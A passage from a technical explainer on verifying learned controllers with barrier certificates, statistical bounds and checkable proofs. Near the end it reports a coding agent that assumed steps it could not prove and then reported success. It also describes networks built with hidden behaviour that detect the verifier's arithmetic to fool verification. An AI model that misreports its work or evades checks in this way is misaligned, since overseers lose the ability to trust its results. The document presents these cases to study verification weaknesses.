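2. Find the trajectories that violate the step condition at least as badly as the worst one in the compression set, which is empty at first.
3. Compare the weight changes that would reduce these violations with the change that the compression set calls for. If one of them points in a conflicting direction, follow it and add its trajectory to the compression set. Otherwise, follow the compression set.
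4. Repeat from step 2 until the worst violation stops shrinking.

If some trajectories still violate the certificate, an outer loop discards the whole compression set from the data and trains again on the rest. This lets an engineer drop trajectories that no certificate fits. The discarded trajectories still count towards k because they influenced the result, so each one raises the bound.

The guarantee holds only if training on the compression set alone reproduces the certificate. The stopping test in step 4 uses the worst violation over all the training data, so a run on the compression set might stop at a different point. Anyone who implements the method should rerun training on that set and compare the weights.

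Paccagnan and colleagues describe a more general procedure, Pick-to-Learn, that works with any training algorithm. It trains on a small subset of the data, adds the remaining point that most violates the desired property, and retrains, repeating until no remaining point violates it. This closely resembles the search with counterexamples, except that the counterexamples can come only from recorded runs. The fewer counterexamples the procedure needs, the better the bound.

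### The experiments

Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵ in their main experiments, and repeated each experiment five times. They report the average bounds but not the sizes of the compression sets, so the sizes in the table are inferred from the equation above. The last column gives the bound from checking whether each of the 1,000 trajectories had the desired property, without training a certificate.

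| System and property | Certificate bound | Approximate compression set | Bound from direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, reaching a goal | 2.6% | 4 to 5 | 1.1% |
| 2 variables, safety | 4.4% | 14 to 15 | 1.1% |
| 2 variables, reaching a goal safely | 3.5% | 9 | 1.1% |
| 8 variables, safety | 1.9% | 1 to 2 | 1.1% |
| 2 variables, some runs unsafe | 38.7% | 305 | 3.8% |

For the first three rows, Rickard and colleagues also tested the certificates on additional trajectories and found no violations. Training took 2 to 4.5 hours on average, while the direct check took a few seconds. The system with eight variables needed only 0.28 seconds of training because its initial and unsafe sets were easy to separate.

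The last row shows the drawback of discarding runs. About 1.3% of runs in this system were unsafe, so discarding around 13 of the 1,000 should have been enough. The algorithm discarded about 305 because it removes an entire compression set each time. Training took nine hours. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight and suggest using more samples to tighten it. Still, a method that requires every run to be safe could not have produced a certificate for this system.

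The direct check's bound was lower in every row, so the certificate has to be useful for something else, such as a starting point for designing a controller. Even then, it is simpler to train on 500 of the trajectories and use the other 500 as fresh trials. If the certificate passes all 500, the bound at the same confidence is 2.3%, which is lower than the certificate bound for every two-variable system. The compression method gives a tighter bound than this split when the compression set contains at most about three trajectories. It therefore seems most useful when runs are hard to obtain and the certificate is easy to find. If another thousand runs are feasible, fresh trials are better.

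### Sampling states instead of runs

Other methods sample pairs of a state and its successor from the whole state space. One of them, by Nejati and colleagues, requires the certificate to satisfy the conditions with a margin at the samples, then uses Lipschitz constants to extend them to every state in between. With the stated confidence, every trajectory is then safe up to the chosen horizon, which is a stronger result than a bound on runs.

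This method requires more prior knowledge and many more samples. The engineer must know the Lipschitz constants and something about the sampling distribution, and must be able to start the system in any state, including dangerous ones. As with grids on a known model, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. When Rickard and colleagues applied the method to a motor with two variables, it needed 257,149 samples for 99% confidence. Their own method used 1,000 trajectories and gave a violation level of 1% at the same confidence. For a system with four variables, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, while their method gave a violation level of 2.0% with 1,000 trajectories.

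Trajectory methods also need Lipschitz constants for continuous-time systems, because a run may break the condition between two recorded states. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) therefore tightens the step condition by a margin proportional to the longest gap between recordings. The margin also depends on the system's maximum speed, the steepness of the certificate and how quickly both can change. On a two-variable jet engine model, 1,000 trajectories gave a violation level of 1.5% at 99% confidence.

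Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, avoid exponential growth by allowing the conditions to fail in a small part of the state space. They study stochastic differential equations, which describe continuous motion with random disturbances, and want a high probability of reaching a goal before any unsafe state. Unlike Rickard and colleagues, they need to know the equations, including the size of the disturbances, and they use sampling only to replace the proof that the conditions hold at every state.

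They first train a network as a stochastic barrier, then freeze everything except its last layer. The barrier is linear in the remaining m weights, so a linear program can choose them such that every sampled state satisfies the conditions. This is an example of the *scenario approach*, which replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. With confidence 1 − β, the conditions then fail on at most a share ε of the states if the number of samples is at least

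2(ln(1/β) + m)/ε.

The number of state variables does not appear here either. For a system with ten variables and β = 10⁻⁹, 100,000 samples took 9.5 seconds and gave ε = 0.13%, while a million samples took 94 seconds and gave ε = 0.013%. A second method by Kong and colleagues, which bounds the conditions over whole regions, covers every state but took almost 32 hours for five variables.

But this ε is a share of states, not of trajectories. Every trajectory might pass through the small region where the conditions fail. In ten dimensions, that region can still be wide, since a cube with 0.13% of the volume has sides about half as long as the full cube's. Kong and colleagues state that their safety probability holds only if the conditions are also true in the remaining region. A violation level of 0.13% for states therefore can't be compared with 1.9% for trajectories.

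Other methods assume that engineers know how the system responds to a disturbance, such as wind, but not how likely each disturbance is. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) samples disturbances and derives guarantees for a limited number of steps. Its general bound depends on the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the family of possible barriers is. With a VC dimension of 10, a violation level of 1% and 99% confidence, the bound requires 44,466 samples. For barriers that are linear in their parameters, the paper also uses the scenario approach, which requires fewer samples. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) also assumes known dynamics and extends the guarantees to unlimited time.

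### Recovering the model from one run

Wooding and colleagues, whose k-inductive certificate appeared earlier, use data to recover the dynamics and then prove the conditions with a solver. They assume the next state is a weighted sum of known terms, such as x₁, x₂ or sin²(x₁), with unknown weights. The list of these terms is called the *dictionary*.

The vehicle shows how little data this can take. Suppose the engineer knows that the next distance has the form d′ = pd + qv, but not the values of p and q. One recorded run goes from (20, 3) to (17, 2) and then to d = 15. This gives two equations,

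20p + 3q = 17 and 17p + 2q = 15,

whose only solution is p = 1 and q = −1. The data have recovered d′ = d − v exactly, for every state.

In general, there must be at least as many samples as terms in the dictionary, and the samples must differ enough for the equations to have a unique solution. Wooding and colleagues used a single trajectory of length 7 for a dictionary of six terms. The requirement grows slowly. A dictionary of all products of up to three out of ten state variables, with repetition allowed, has 285 terms. The solver is likely to reach its limits long before collecting enough data becomes a problem.

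If the assumptions hold, the result is a proof for every state in the modelled region, with no violation level. The dictionary must contain every term in the true dynamics, and the recordings must be free of noise. Wooding and colleagues mention extensions for noisy data and for missing terms of bounded size, but their experiments use neither.

| Method | Must know in advance | What the guarantee covers | Samples needed |
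|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh trials | how to draw runs as in operation | share of new runs | about ln(1/β)/ε if none fail |
| Rickard and colleagues, discrete time | the same, plus initial and unsafe sets | share of new runs | depends on the compression set |
| State pairs with Lipschitz constants | Lipschitz constants, sampling distribution | every run up to the horizon | exponential in state variables |
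| Kong and colleagues | full equations, including disturbances | share of states | linear in last-layer weights |
| Wooding and colleagues | every term in the dynamics, noise-free data | every state in the modelled region | at least one per term |

A missing term can go unnoticed if the engineer records only as many transitions as there are unknown weights, because the equations may still fit perfectly. Extra transitions test the fit. In the example, a third transition should also satisfy d′ = d − v, and if it doesn't, either the dictionary is incomplete or the measurements are noisy. A missing term that matters only at high speed will show up only if the vehicle drives fast in some of the recordings. It therefore makes sense to find and prove an invariant using the recovered model, then test it in new trials on the real machine.

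## When the invariant and the controller share data

Runs of a real machine are expensive, so engineers are tempted to use the same recordings to train the controller, find the invariant and judge the result. Whether this reuse does harm depends on the kind of check. It doesn't weaken a sound proof over every state of a correct model, because the three conditions on an invariant don't depend on where the candidate came from. If someone had guessed d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 from recordings of the vehicle's own controller, the proof would be the same.

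*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses one training set for both a controller and a certificate of stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. The training set includes counterexamples from both numerical searches and an SMT solver. The method accepts a candidate only if the solver finds no violation in the region it checks and a separate calculation covers the area near the target. This final proof doesn't use the training set, so it holds however much the controller and the certificate influenced each other during training.

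### Logs that never contradict a bad invariant

Without a proof, sharing data can hide a false invariant. Suppose an engineer has no model of the vehicle and fits an invariant to recorded drives of the cautious controller, which brakes at d ≤ 9. The candidate d ≥ 0 fits every drive, because this controller never reaches the states, such as (1, 3), that would refute it.

The engineer then retrains the controller to drive faster, and the new version brakes only at d ≤ 5. One of its drives ends like this:

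| State | Learned invariant d ≥ 0 | Room left, d − v(v + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 3) | holds | 3 |
| (6, 3) | holds | 0 |
| (3, 3) | holds | −3 |
| (0, 2) | holds | −3 |
| (−2, 1) | fails | crash |

The last chance to brake is at (6, 3). The learned invariant still holds two steps later, and even software that checks one step ahead would raise an alarm only at (0, 2). If the new controller always keeps speed 3 until it brakes, every drive ends this way, because it needs a distance of 6 but starts braking at 5, 4 or 3. A thousand clean drives of the old controller would have supported a violation level of 0.46% for that controller only.

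The logs could have produced a better invariant. If the learner records the smallest distance at each speed, and the logs include the worst case, it finds 1, 2, 4 and 7 for speeds 0 to 3. These are the minimum distances given by d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 + 1, the small but correct invariant from the section on counterexamples. The new controller leaves this invariant at (6, 3), just in time to brake. But both it and d ≥ 0 hold throughout the logs, so the logs provide no basis for preferring the better one, and a learner that favours simple formulas will choose d ≥ 0.

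A controller determines which states appear in its logs, so the states it avoids are missing from both its own data and the invariant's. Both networks have to extrapolate in those states, which are where the check matters most. Giving each network a separate half of the logs doesn't help, because both halves are missing the same states.

Robotics researchers have run into this gap in practice. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) examines a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how close to failure an action will bring the system. The critic usually learns from a *replay buffer* (a store of past transitions) that holds only the actions of a cautious safety policy. In a task with a bag on a table, that policy may never grasp the bag, but in operation the critic has to evaluate actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which were rare or absent in its training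 data.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) traces actual failures to a similar cause. Its system switches from a task policy to a safety policy when it detects danger. In the cart-pole experiments, all the mistakes happened after the switch, which had come too late, and the analysis suggests that the safety policy had little training on the states it took over in. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three repetitions, while the worst led to more than 25.

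### What the proof takes as given

A proof can have the same gap in its assumptions, for example when it relies on a learned dynamics model. Suppose the last six units before the wall are icy, so the brakes have no effect there at speed 3. The cautious controller travels at speed 3 only when d ≥ 7, so the brakes work every time in its logs, and a model fitted to those logs predicts that braking always reduces the speed by one.

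An engineer trains a controller that brakes at d ≤ 8 and proves the invariant d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 on the learned model. The proof is correct, since from d ≥ 9 the vehicle gets no closer than 6 in one step. On the real road, the vehicle holds its speed at (9, 3), reaches (6, 3), brakes without effect and crashes. The engineer can guard against this by restricting the invariant to states that the data cover. With the smaller invariant d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 + 1, the same controller fails the step condition at (9, 3), so the engineer learns before the crash that the proof doesn't extend to the ice.

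The unsafe set may also come from data. Engineers cannot easily specify which terrain will flip an off-road vehicle, so they sometimes infer the constraint from the behaviour of experts who drive safely. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, which control theorists call the *backward reachable tube*, rather than the set of failures.

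An expert who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is unavoidable. Avoiding the trees and avoiding this larger set of states therefore lead to the same best driving, so safe demonstrations alone can't tell the two apart. In the idealised version that Qadri and colleagues analyse, a classifier separates the states that an unconstrained driver visits from those that the expert visits, and one round of this classification recovers the entire larger set.

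For the vehicle, the inferred unsafe set would be d < v(v + 1)/2 instead of d < 0, and it depends on the brakes of the expert's vehicle. If worn brakes need two steps for each unit of speed, stopping from speed 3 takes 12 units of distance instead of 6. The inferred labels would still mark (6, 3) as safe, although a crash is now certain. With better brakes, the labels would mark as unsafe some states from which the vehicle can easily stop. Using the complement of the inferred set directly as the invariant leaves the problem with worn brakes in place. Proving a new invariant for the current brakes, with the inferred set as the unsafe set, avoids that problem because the inferred set includes every real crash.

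The third common assumption is that the state is correct. Suppose a network trained on the cautious controller's drives estimates the distance from camera images. Its training data contains no images taken so close to the wall at speed 3, and at (6, 3) it outputs (9, 3). A shield with the correct invariant calculates that holding the speed will lead to (6, 3), which is inside the invariant, and allows it. The vehicle actually moves to (3, 3) and can no longer stop in time. The controller and the shield both use the wrong distance, so neither corrects the other. Giving the shield a separate distance sensor would help more here than improving the invariant.

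### The price of reusing samples

Reusing data weakens a statistical check by an amount one can calculate. Suppose 1,000 independent runs all satisfy a candidate invariant. If the engineer fixed the candidate before the runs, they can claim with 99% confidence that it fails in at most about 0.46% of runs. The runs support only a weaker claim if the engineer picked the candidate because it fits them. For example, if a million candidates each fail in 1% of runs, each has a 0.0043% chance of passing all 1,000, so on average 43 of them pass. An engineer who picks one of these and claims the 0.46% bound is wrong, because its true failure rate is 1%.

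The *union bound* corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Among M candidates, the probability that any with a violation level above ε passes N runs is therefore at most M(1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to β gives

ε = 1 − (β/M)^(1/N).

For a million candidates, 1,000 runs and β = 0.01, the bound is about 1.8%. This is only four times the bound for a single candidate, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The list of candidates must be one the engineer could have written before seeing the data.

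This tolerance is too small for a neural network. With a million parameters of 32 bits each, there are 2^32,000,000 possible networks, and the formula gives a violation level of practically 100%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 2.2 billion runs without a failure. Paccagnan and colleagues similarly criticize bounds based on the VC dimension for treating every network in the class alike and for often being too loose to be informative.

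Compression bounds are tighter because they count subsets of the data instead of networks. If five of the 1,000 runs completely determine the trained network, there are at most as many possible networks as ways to choose five runs, about eight trillion, regardless of the number of weights. The other 995 runs serve as trials. A union bound over these choices would give 3.4% if the engineer knew in advance that five runs would be enough. The theorem behind Pick-to-Learn gives 1.7% without that knowledge.

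*PAC-Bayes* bounds take another route. The designer chooses a probability distribution over controllers before seeing the data, called the *prior*, and then another one, Q, that fits the data well. In a classic version that Paccagnan and colleagues quote, the average failure rate of a controller drawn from Q is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

failure rate on the data + √((KL + ln(2√N/β))/(2N)),

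where KL measures how far Q has moved from the prior. With 1,000 runs, no failures and 99% confidence, this is 6.6% if the data did not change the distribution at all, and 17% if KL is 50. Other versions are tighter, but they all charge for distance from the prior. Designers therefore often set aside part of the data to choose a good prior, which brings back the split that the method was meant to avoid.

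Another drawback is that the guarantee covers a controller drawn at random, while a machine normally runs a single fixed one. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) overcomes this for linear systems with a quadratic cost, where the bound also holds for the distribution's average controller. Minimising the bound also gives a training method, which lowered the cost on held-out data in a small simulated system when training data were scarce. However, the certificate covers only the average cost, which can be low even if rare runs are unsafe.

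### Runs from the wrong controller

Even the compression theorem requires trajectories drawn independently from one fixed closed loop, a condition that is easy to break here. Rickard and colleagues can train and certify a certificate on the same trajectories because theirs meet this condition. The trajectories that trained the controller do not, because reinforcement learning produces them with a long series of earlier controllers, each of which learned from the runs before it. A small compression set does not make these trajectories independent draws from the final closed loop.

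The engineer therefore has to freeze the controller and collect new runs, which can be used both to train the certificate and to certify it. Training can still start from a certificate fitted to the old logs, because the initial weights only have to be independent of the new runs. Rickard and colleagues have yet to complete their work on designing the controller and the certificate together.

Pick-to-Learn is an apparent exception, since it certifies a controller on the same data used to design it. In the control problems that Paccagnan and colleagues describe, however, a data point is an outside influence, such as a recorded sequence of wind gusts. The controller doesn't affect the wind, so the same recording is equally relevant to every version of the controller. But working out how a new controller would have fared in an old gust requires a dynamics model or a way to reproduce the gust.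 A log of states and actions alone isn't enough, because a different controller would have visited different states.

A similar question arises with the two-stage method of Kong and colleagues. The second stage refits only the last layer at sampled states, and its theorem takes as given the certificate and any learned controller from the first stage.

This requires second-stage samples that had no influence on the first stage. The certificate for the system with ten variables has 4,929 weights, of which 65 are in the last layer. If the first stage had used the same samples, the other 4,864 weights would also depend on them, and the formula for the number of samples doesn't account for this dependence because it counts only the last layer. Kong and colleagues don't state whether they drew new samples. Drawing them would take almost no extra work, because the samples are states from a distribution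 they choose, and they know the equations.

Their experiments also show why a good fit in training is weak evidence. To test whether training alone was enough, they ran the second stage with the first-stage certificate unchanged. In every case study, at least one sampled state violated a condition.

### Tuning on one test set

Teams often keep a test set separate from the training data but reuse it many times. Suppose the test set is a list of 1,000 starting states from which a simulator can run any new controller. A team tests a controller, changes it after a failure and tests again, up to 20 times, until a version passes every run.

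The union bound depends on how much the team learns from each test. If the team learns only whether the controller passed, each attempt has only one possible history, in which all earlier attempts failed. At most 20 controllers are then possible, and the bound is 0.76%. If the team also sees the number of failures and uses it to decide on the next change, the twentieth controller may depend on 19 such numbers. That allows up to 10⁵⁷ controllers, and the bound rises to 12.7%. This is a worst case, since no real team would exploit the numbers so thoroughly, but nobody can prove how far below it a particular team stayed.

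Using new starting states for every attempt would prevent the second problem but not the first. With 20 attempts, an unsafe controller still has 20 chances to pass by luck, so the bound is still 0.76%. To claim 0.46%, the team has to reserve a final test set and use it once, on a version it has already chosen.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, showed how to answer many questions with one test set by revealing less about it. Their method compares the results on the training and test data, reports the training result if the two roughly agree, and otherwise reports the test result with some random noise. Later evidence suggested that repeated use does less damage in practice than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, an image collection on which researchers had tuned models for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage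 points lower on the new set, but models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too, which suggests that the drop came more from harder images than from tuning.

That is only limited reassurance for safety claims, because an error of several percentage points can leave a ranking of image classifiers unchanged but would invalidate a claimed violation level of 0.46%. Teams also tend to inspect the failed runs and add them to the training data, as in any search based on counterexamples. Pick-to-Learn makes this legitimate by fixing in advance the rule for choosing the next failure and counting every chosen run against the bound. Paccagnan and colleagues also let the designer compare the designs from every step and keep the best one. With 1,000 data points and 99% confidence overall, allowing this comparison raises the bound from 1.7% to 2.6% for a design that depends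 on five of those points.

### Controllers trained with their own check

Much recent work trains the learned controller together with the certificate or shield meant to guard it, which can hide errors in the certificate. One example is the flawed candidate h = d with the usual training loss for the step condition, max(0, −h(x′)). Braking affects only the speed, so the next distance is d − v whatever the controller does. The loss is therefore the same whether or not the controller brakes, even at (6, 3), where braking is the only way to prevent a crash. After training, the controller and certificate agree at every state before the final one, but this agreement doesn't show whether the certificate is right.

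*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) starts with a controller and certificate trained together on an unknown system. The method monitors new runs for violations and retrains both networks on them until the monitor finds none. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that correctness can't be guaranteed in this setting without further assumptions about the dynamics. A final round without violations still counts as a fresh trial if its runs are new and nobody changes the networks afterwards, subject to the correction for repeated attempts. Cao, Wu and colleagues start from the same concern, that the condition on a learned stochastic barrier may hold on the training data and fail elsewhere. They test it on trajectories from the deployed system, which the training couldn't have used.

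A shield can introduce errors into training data if the log stores the action the network proposed instead of the one the vehicle executed. Suppose the network proposes holding speed at (6, 3), but the shield brakes and the vehicle moves to (3, 2). The log then falsely records that holding speed at (6, 3) leads to (3, 2), and a safety critic trained on it learns that holding speed there is harmless. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this error and avoids it by training the critic on the executed action.

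Two further systems from 2026 deliberately train the controller through its shield. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the controller learns to avoid unnecessary overrides and keeps the same shield in operation as in training. In *FAITH* (2026), the safety critic, the backup controller and the shield all learn from one replay buffer, while the main controller learns only to do its task, with no safety term in its reward. *FAITH* states that its lemma "is not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because the learned shield only approximates the one in the lemma.

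The shared buffer in FAITH keeps old unsafe and nearly unsafe transitions, which a separate data set from the finished controller would lack. But training this way does little to steer the controller away from dangerous actions that the shield fails to block. Few overrides may then mean either that the controller has become safe or that it has moved to states where the shield is wrong. One has to test the controller and shield as a single system rather than rely on the shield's record during training.

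### Separate versions with the same mistakes

Multiplying the failure rates of the controller and the shield gives the rate at which they fail together only if their errors are independent. If the controller proposes something unsafe in 0.5% of situations and the shield errs in 0.5%, independent errors would coincide in 0.0025% of situations. Suppose instead that the data cover 99% of situations well and neither component ever errs there, but each errs half the time in the remaining 1%. Each still has an overall error rate of 0.5%. If their errors are independent within the difficult 1%, they fail together in a quarter of those situations, which is 0.25% of all situations and a hundred times the first estimate. The overall correlation comes entirely from the same situations being difficult for both.

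Software engineers have found that even programs written separately by different people can fail on the same inputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs to one specification, working separately, and ran each program on a million inputs. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Advocates of redundant software objected that the students' work didn't represent professional development. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence. Their experiment doesn't rule out that a second version can reduce failures. A shield may likewise reduce a controller's failures, but that doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

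For learned components, separate sources of data are therefore more useful than separate teams or networks. If two teams each record their own drives of the cautious controller, neither will have data for the states at speed 3 near the wall. Someone has to put the vehicle into those states deliberately, in a simulator or on a test track with a soft wall.

| Kind of check | Effect of shared data | Remedy |
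|---|---|---|
| Sound proof on a correct model | None | None needed |
| Sound proof with a learned model, unsafe set or state estimator | Gaps in the data become false assumptions | Exclude states without data, allow for errors in the proof, and test the assumptions in new runs |
| Invariant fitted to the controller's logs, without a proof | The logs can't refute a bad invariant, and it may give no warning after retraining | Add states that the controller avoids |
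| Failure bound from the runs that trained the controller | The bound is invalid | Freeze the controller and run it afresh |
| Compression bound for a certificate | None, if the runs are independent draws from the frozen closed loop | Keep these runs out of the controller's training and the initial weights |
| Last layer fitted to sampled states | The bound is invalid if the same samples trained the other layers | Draw new samples for the last layer |
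| Repeated tests on one test set | The bound rises with every attempt, and faster if the team sees details | Keep a final test set and use it once |
| Shield trained together with the controller | Both may fail in the same states | Test them as one system, with data from another source |

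## Having the proof checked independently

Shared data can't weaken a sound proof, but a faulty verifier can produce a false one. Suppose a regulator receives the vehicle's invariant with a note that the teacher found no violation. The regulator could confirm a reported violation by simulating it, without trusting anyone. For example, one simulated step from (1, 3) gives (−2, 2), which violates the candidate d ≥ 0. But simulating a step can't confirm that no counterexample exists, because that claim covers every state.

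Verifiers sometimes give this answer wrongly. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that network verifiers repeatedly manipulate large systems of floating-point equations, so rounding errors can make the result false even if the program has no bugs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found four general-purpose solvers, including Z3, that declared problems unsolvable when they had solutions.

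Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. It is more practical for the verifier to write down a proof that a much smaller program can check. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The developer fixes the network file, the dynamics model, the domain (the region of states that the proof covers), the certificate and its conditions. A cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, shows later that nothing has changed.
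2. The teacher produces a *proof object* for each condition, which is a file containing the steps of the proof.
3. The second party generates the queries from the fixed files and checks the proof objects against them on its own machine.
4. Someone confirms that the deployed code computes the function that the proof is about.

In the third step, the second party shouldn't rely on the developer's version of the queries. Philipp found one solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one it was given.

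### A proof made of multipliers

Suppose the vehicle's network has a single hidden neuron r = relu(d − 6) and the output

y = 2r − v − 7,

and the vehicle brakes if y is negative. The claim is that it brakes at every state with d ≤ 9 and v ≥ 0, including fractional values. A violation would need 2r ≥ v + 7. The verifier splits the search into two cases.

When *d* ≤ 6, the neuron outputs 0, so a violation requires 0 ≥ v + 7. Adding v ≥ 0 gives 0 ≥ 7, which is false.

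When *d ≥ 6*, the neuron outputs d − 6, so a violation requires 2d ≥ v + 19. Multiplying 9 ≥ d by 2 and adding the other two inequalities gives 18 ≥ 19, which is also false.

The proof object only has to record the split and the multipliers, which are 1 and 1 in the first case and 2, 1 and 1 in the second. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the variables cancel and leave a false statement. It must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility, or it would accept a proof that left out d ≥ 6.

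Isac and colleagues added this kind of proof to Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks. The proof is a tree in which each branching point splits one neuron into its two cases and each leaf holds multipliers. The multipliers take little extra computation because Marabou's linear solver already combines equations in this way. On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, which added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a proof was usually considerably faster than the original search. Isac and colleagues left smooth activation functions such as tanh for later work.

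Proofs are difficult to check because they can have so many leaves. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking one set of multipliers takes time proportional to the size of the numbers and equations involved, but the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and five outputs, so a leaf needs about 305 multipliers, one per equation. At 8 bytes per multiplier, a proof with a million leaves would take up about 2.4 gigabytes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to make such proofs smaller.

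### Checking the checker

The first checker for Marabou's proofs was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could also make rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The earlier paper *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how the new checker goes through the tree, updates the bounds and equations at each split, and uses exact arithmetic to check the multipliers at each leaf.

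Desmartin and colleagues also proved the central step, that multipliers of the required form rule out a solution. They proved some facts about the rest of the program, including how it handles case splits, but have not yet proved the whole implementation correct. The new checker is more reliable than the C++ version but doesn't scale as well.

Because the proof is checked in exact arithmetic, a multiplier that the verifier rounded badly can make the proof fail but cannot make a false claim pass. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) applies this idea to proofs from any solver that can express its results as fractions. For bound propagation, *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses a small program in Lean, the proof assistant that LLM2Cert also uses, to check the bounds that outside verifiers export. Reimplementing one of the strongest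 of these verifiers entirely in Lean is still in progress.

Even a checker with a correctness proof can report the wrong result. Philipp deliberately swapped two exit calls in one such checker, and the altered program still passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The correctness proof hadn't covered the part of the program that prints the result, and Philipp has since extended the proof to cover it. Philipp also found defects in three existing proof checkers. A second party should therefore test its checker on some corrupted proofs. In the example above, changing the multiplier 2 to 1 should cause a rejection, because d no longer cancels.

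When a bridge predicate splits an invariant's proof into a half about the network and a half about the dynamics, Marabou's proofs can cover the network half if the bridge is linear. The dynamics half needs its own proof object, and Philipp extended Z3 to produce one for linear arithmetic and some products of variables. Verified checkers accepted the proofs for all 3,726 queries in the evaluation, but these came from verifying ordinary programs. Teuber and colleagues handle the dynamics half with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which checks the proof that the envelope is safe. Combining such tools should work for a ReLU controller with simple dynamics, though the second party then has to check that both halves use the same bridge.

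### What Lean checks in LLM2Cert

The argument behind LLM2Cert, the tool that uses a language model to write certificates, has two layers. The first is the general claim that any certificate that meets the stated conditions proves the property. Cao, Song and colleagues proved this in Lean for every type of task. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that checks each step of a proof, accepted all the proofs.

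The second layer is the claim that a particular certificate meets the conditions. The 81 verified certificates had 296 conditions in total, and Lean checked 43 of them. For the other 253, LLM2Cert accepted an SMT solver's answer that no counterexample exists, so most of the second layer depends on answers that a second party can't replay.

One of the tool's own examples, a system with two state variables and a controller, shows the mixture:

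| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller stays within its limits | Answer from the solver cvc5 |
| h ≥ 0 at every initial state | Answer from Z3 |
| h < 0 at every unsafe state | Answer from Z3 |
| h rises wherever h = 0 | Proof checked by Lean's kernel |

The last condition contains a cosine, and the only available solver that handles cosines ran out of time. The language model then wrote a proof that h rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the boundary, and Lean accepted it on the third attempt.

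The language model may write only the body of the proof. The theorem and all definitions are locked, so the model can't make its task easier by changing the claim. An audit rejects placeholders and any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The audit is necessary because a model could otherwise assume the steps it fails to prove. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that did this and then reported success.

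A second party that accepts an LLM2Cert result therefore has to trust Lean's kernel and axioms, the SMT solvers, and the code that translates each system into solver queries and Lean definitions. Sometimes it can avoid trusting the solvers by having Lean check every condition. When Cao, Song and colleagues gave all 296 conditions to Lean, with 15 minutes for each, it verified 64 of the 81 certificates completely. These took almost ten minutes each on average, compared with about four seconds for the certificates that solvers could verify alone, but ten minutes is still short for a certificate that will protect a machine for years.

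### Rounding

Most of these proofs treat the controller as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a vehicle brakes if its network's output is above 0. In some state, the last neuron adds 100, 0.4 and −100. The exact sum is 0.4, so a proof over the real numbers can establish that the vehicle brakes in that state. But if the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, subtracts 100 and gets 0, so the vehicle doesn't brake. Another computer that adds 100 and −100 first gets 0.4, so the vehicle does brake.

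Ordinary processors keep about seven digits in the common 32-bit format, and the same thing happens with 16,777,216 in place of 100 and 1 in place of 0.4.

Researchers have used such effects to mislead verifiers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that exposed false results from two verifiers. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks with hidden behaviour that a verifier missed because of its own rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the deployed computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

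These networks were designed to deceive, so the results don't show how often rounding breaks a proof about an ordinary network. The results matter most when the second party doesn't trust the network's supplier. In an ordinary network, rounding is a danger mainly where the proof has almost no margin, as with the vehicle in continuous time, whose certificate changes at a rate of exactly zero under full braking.

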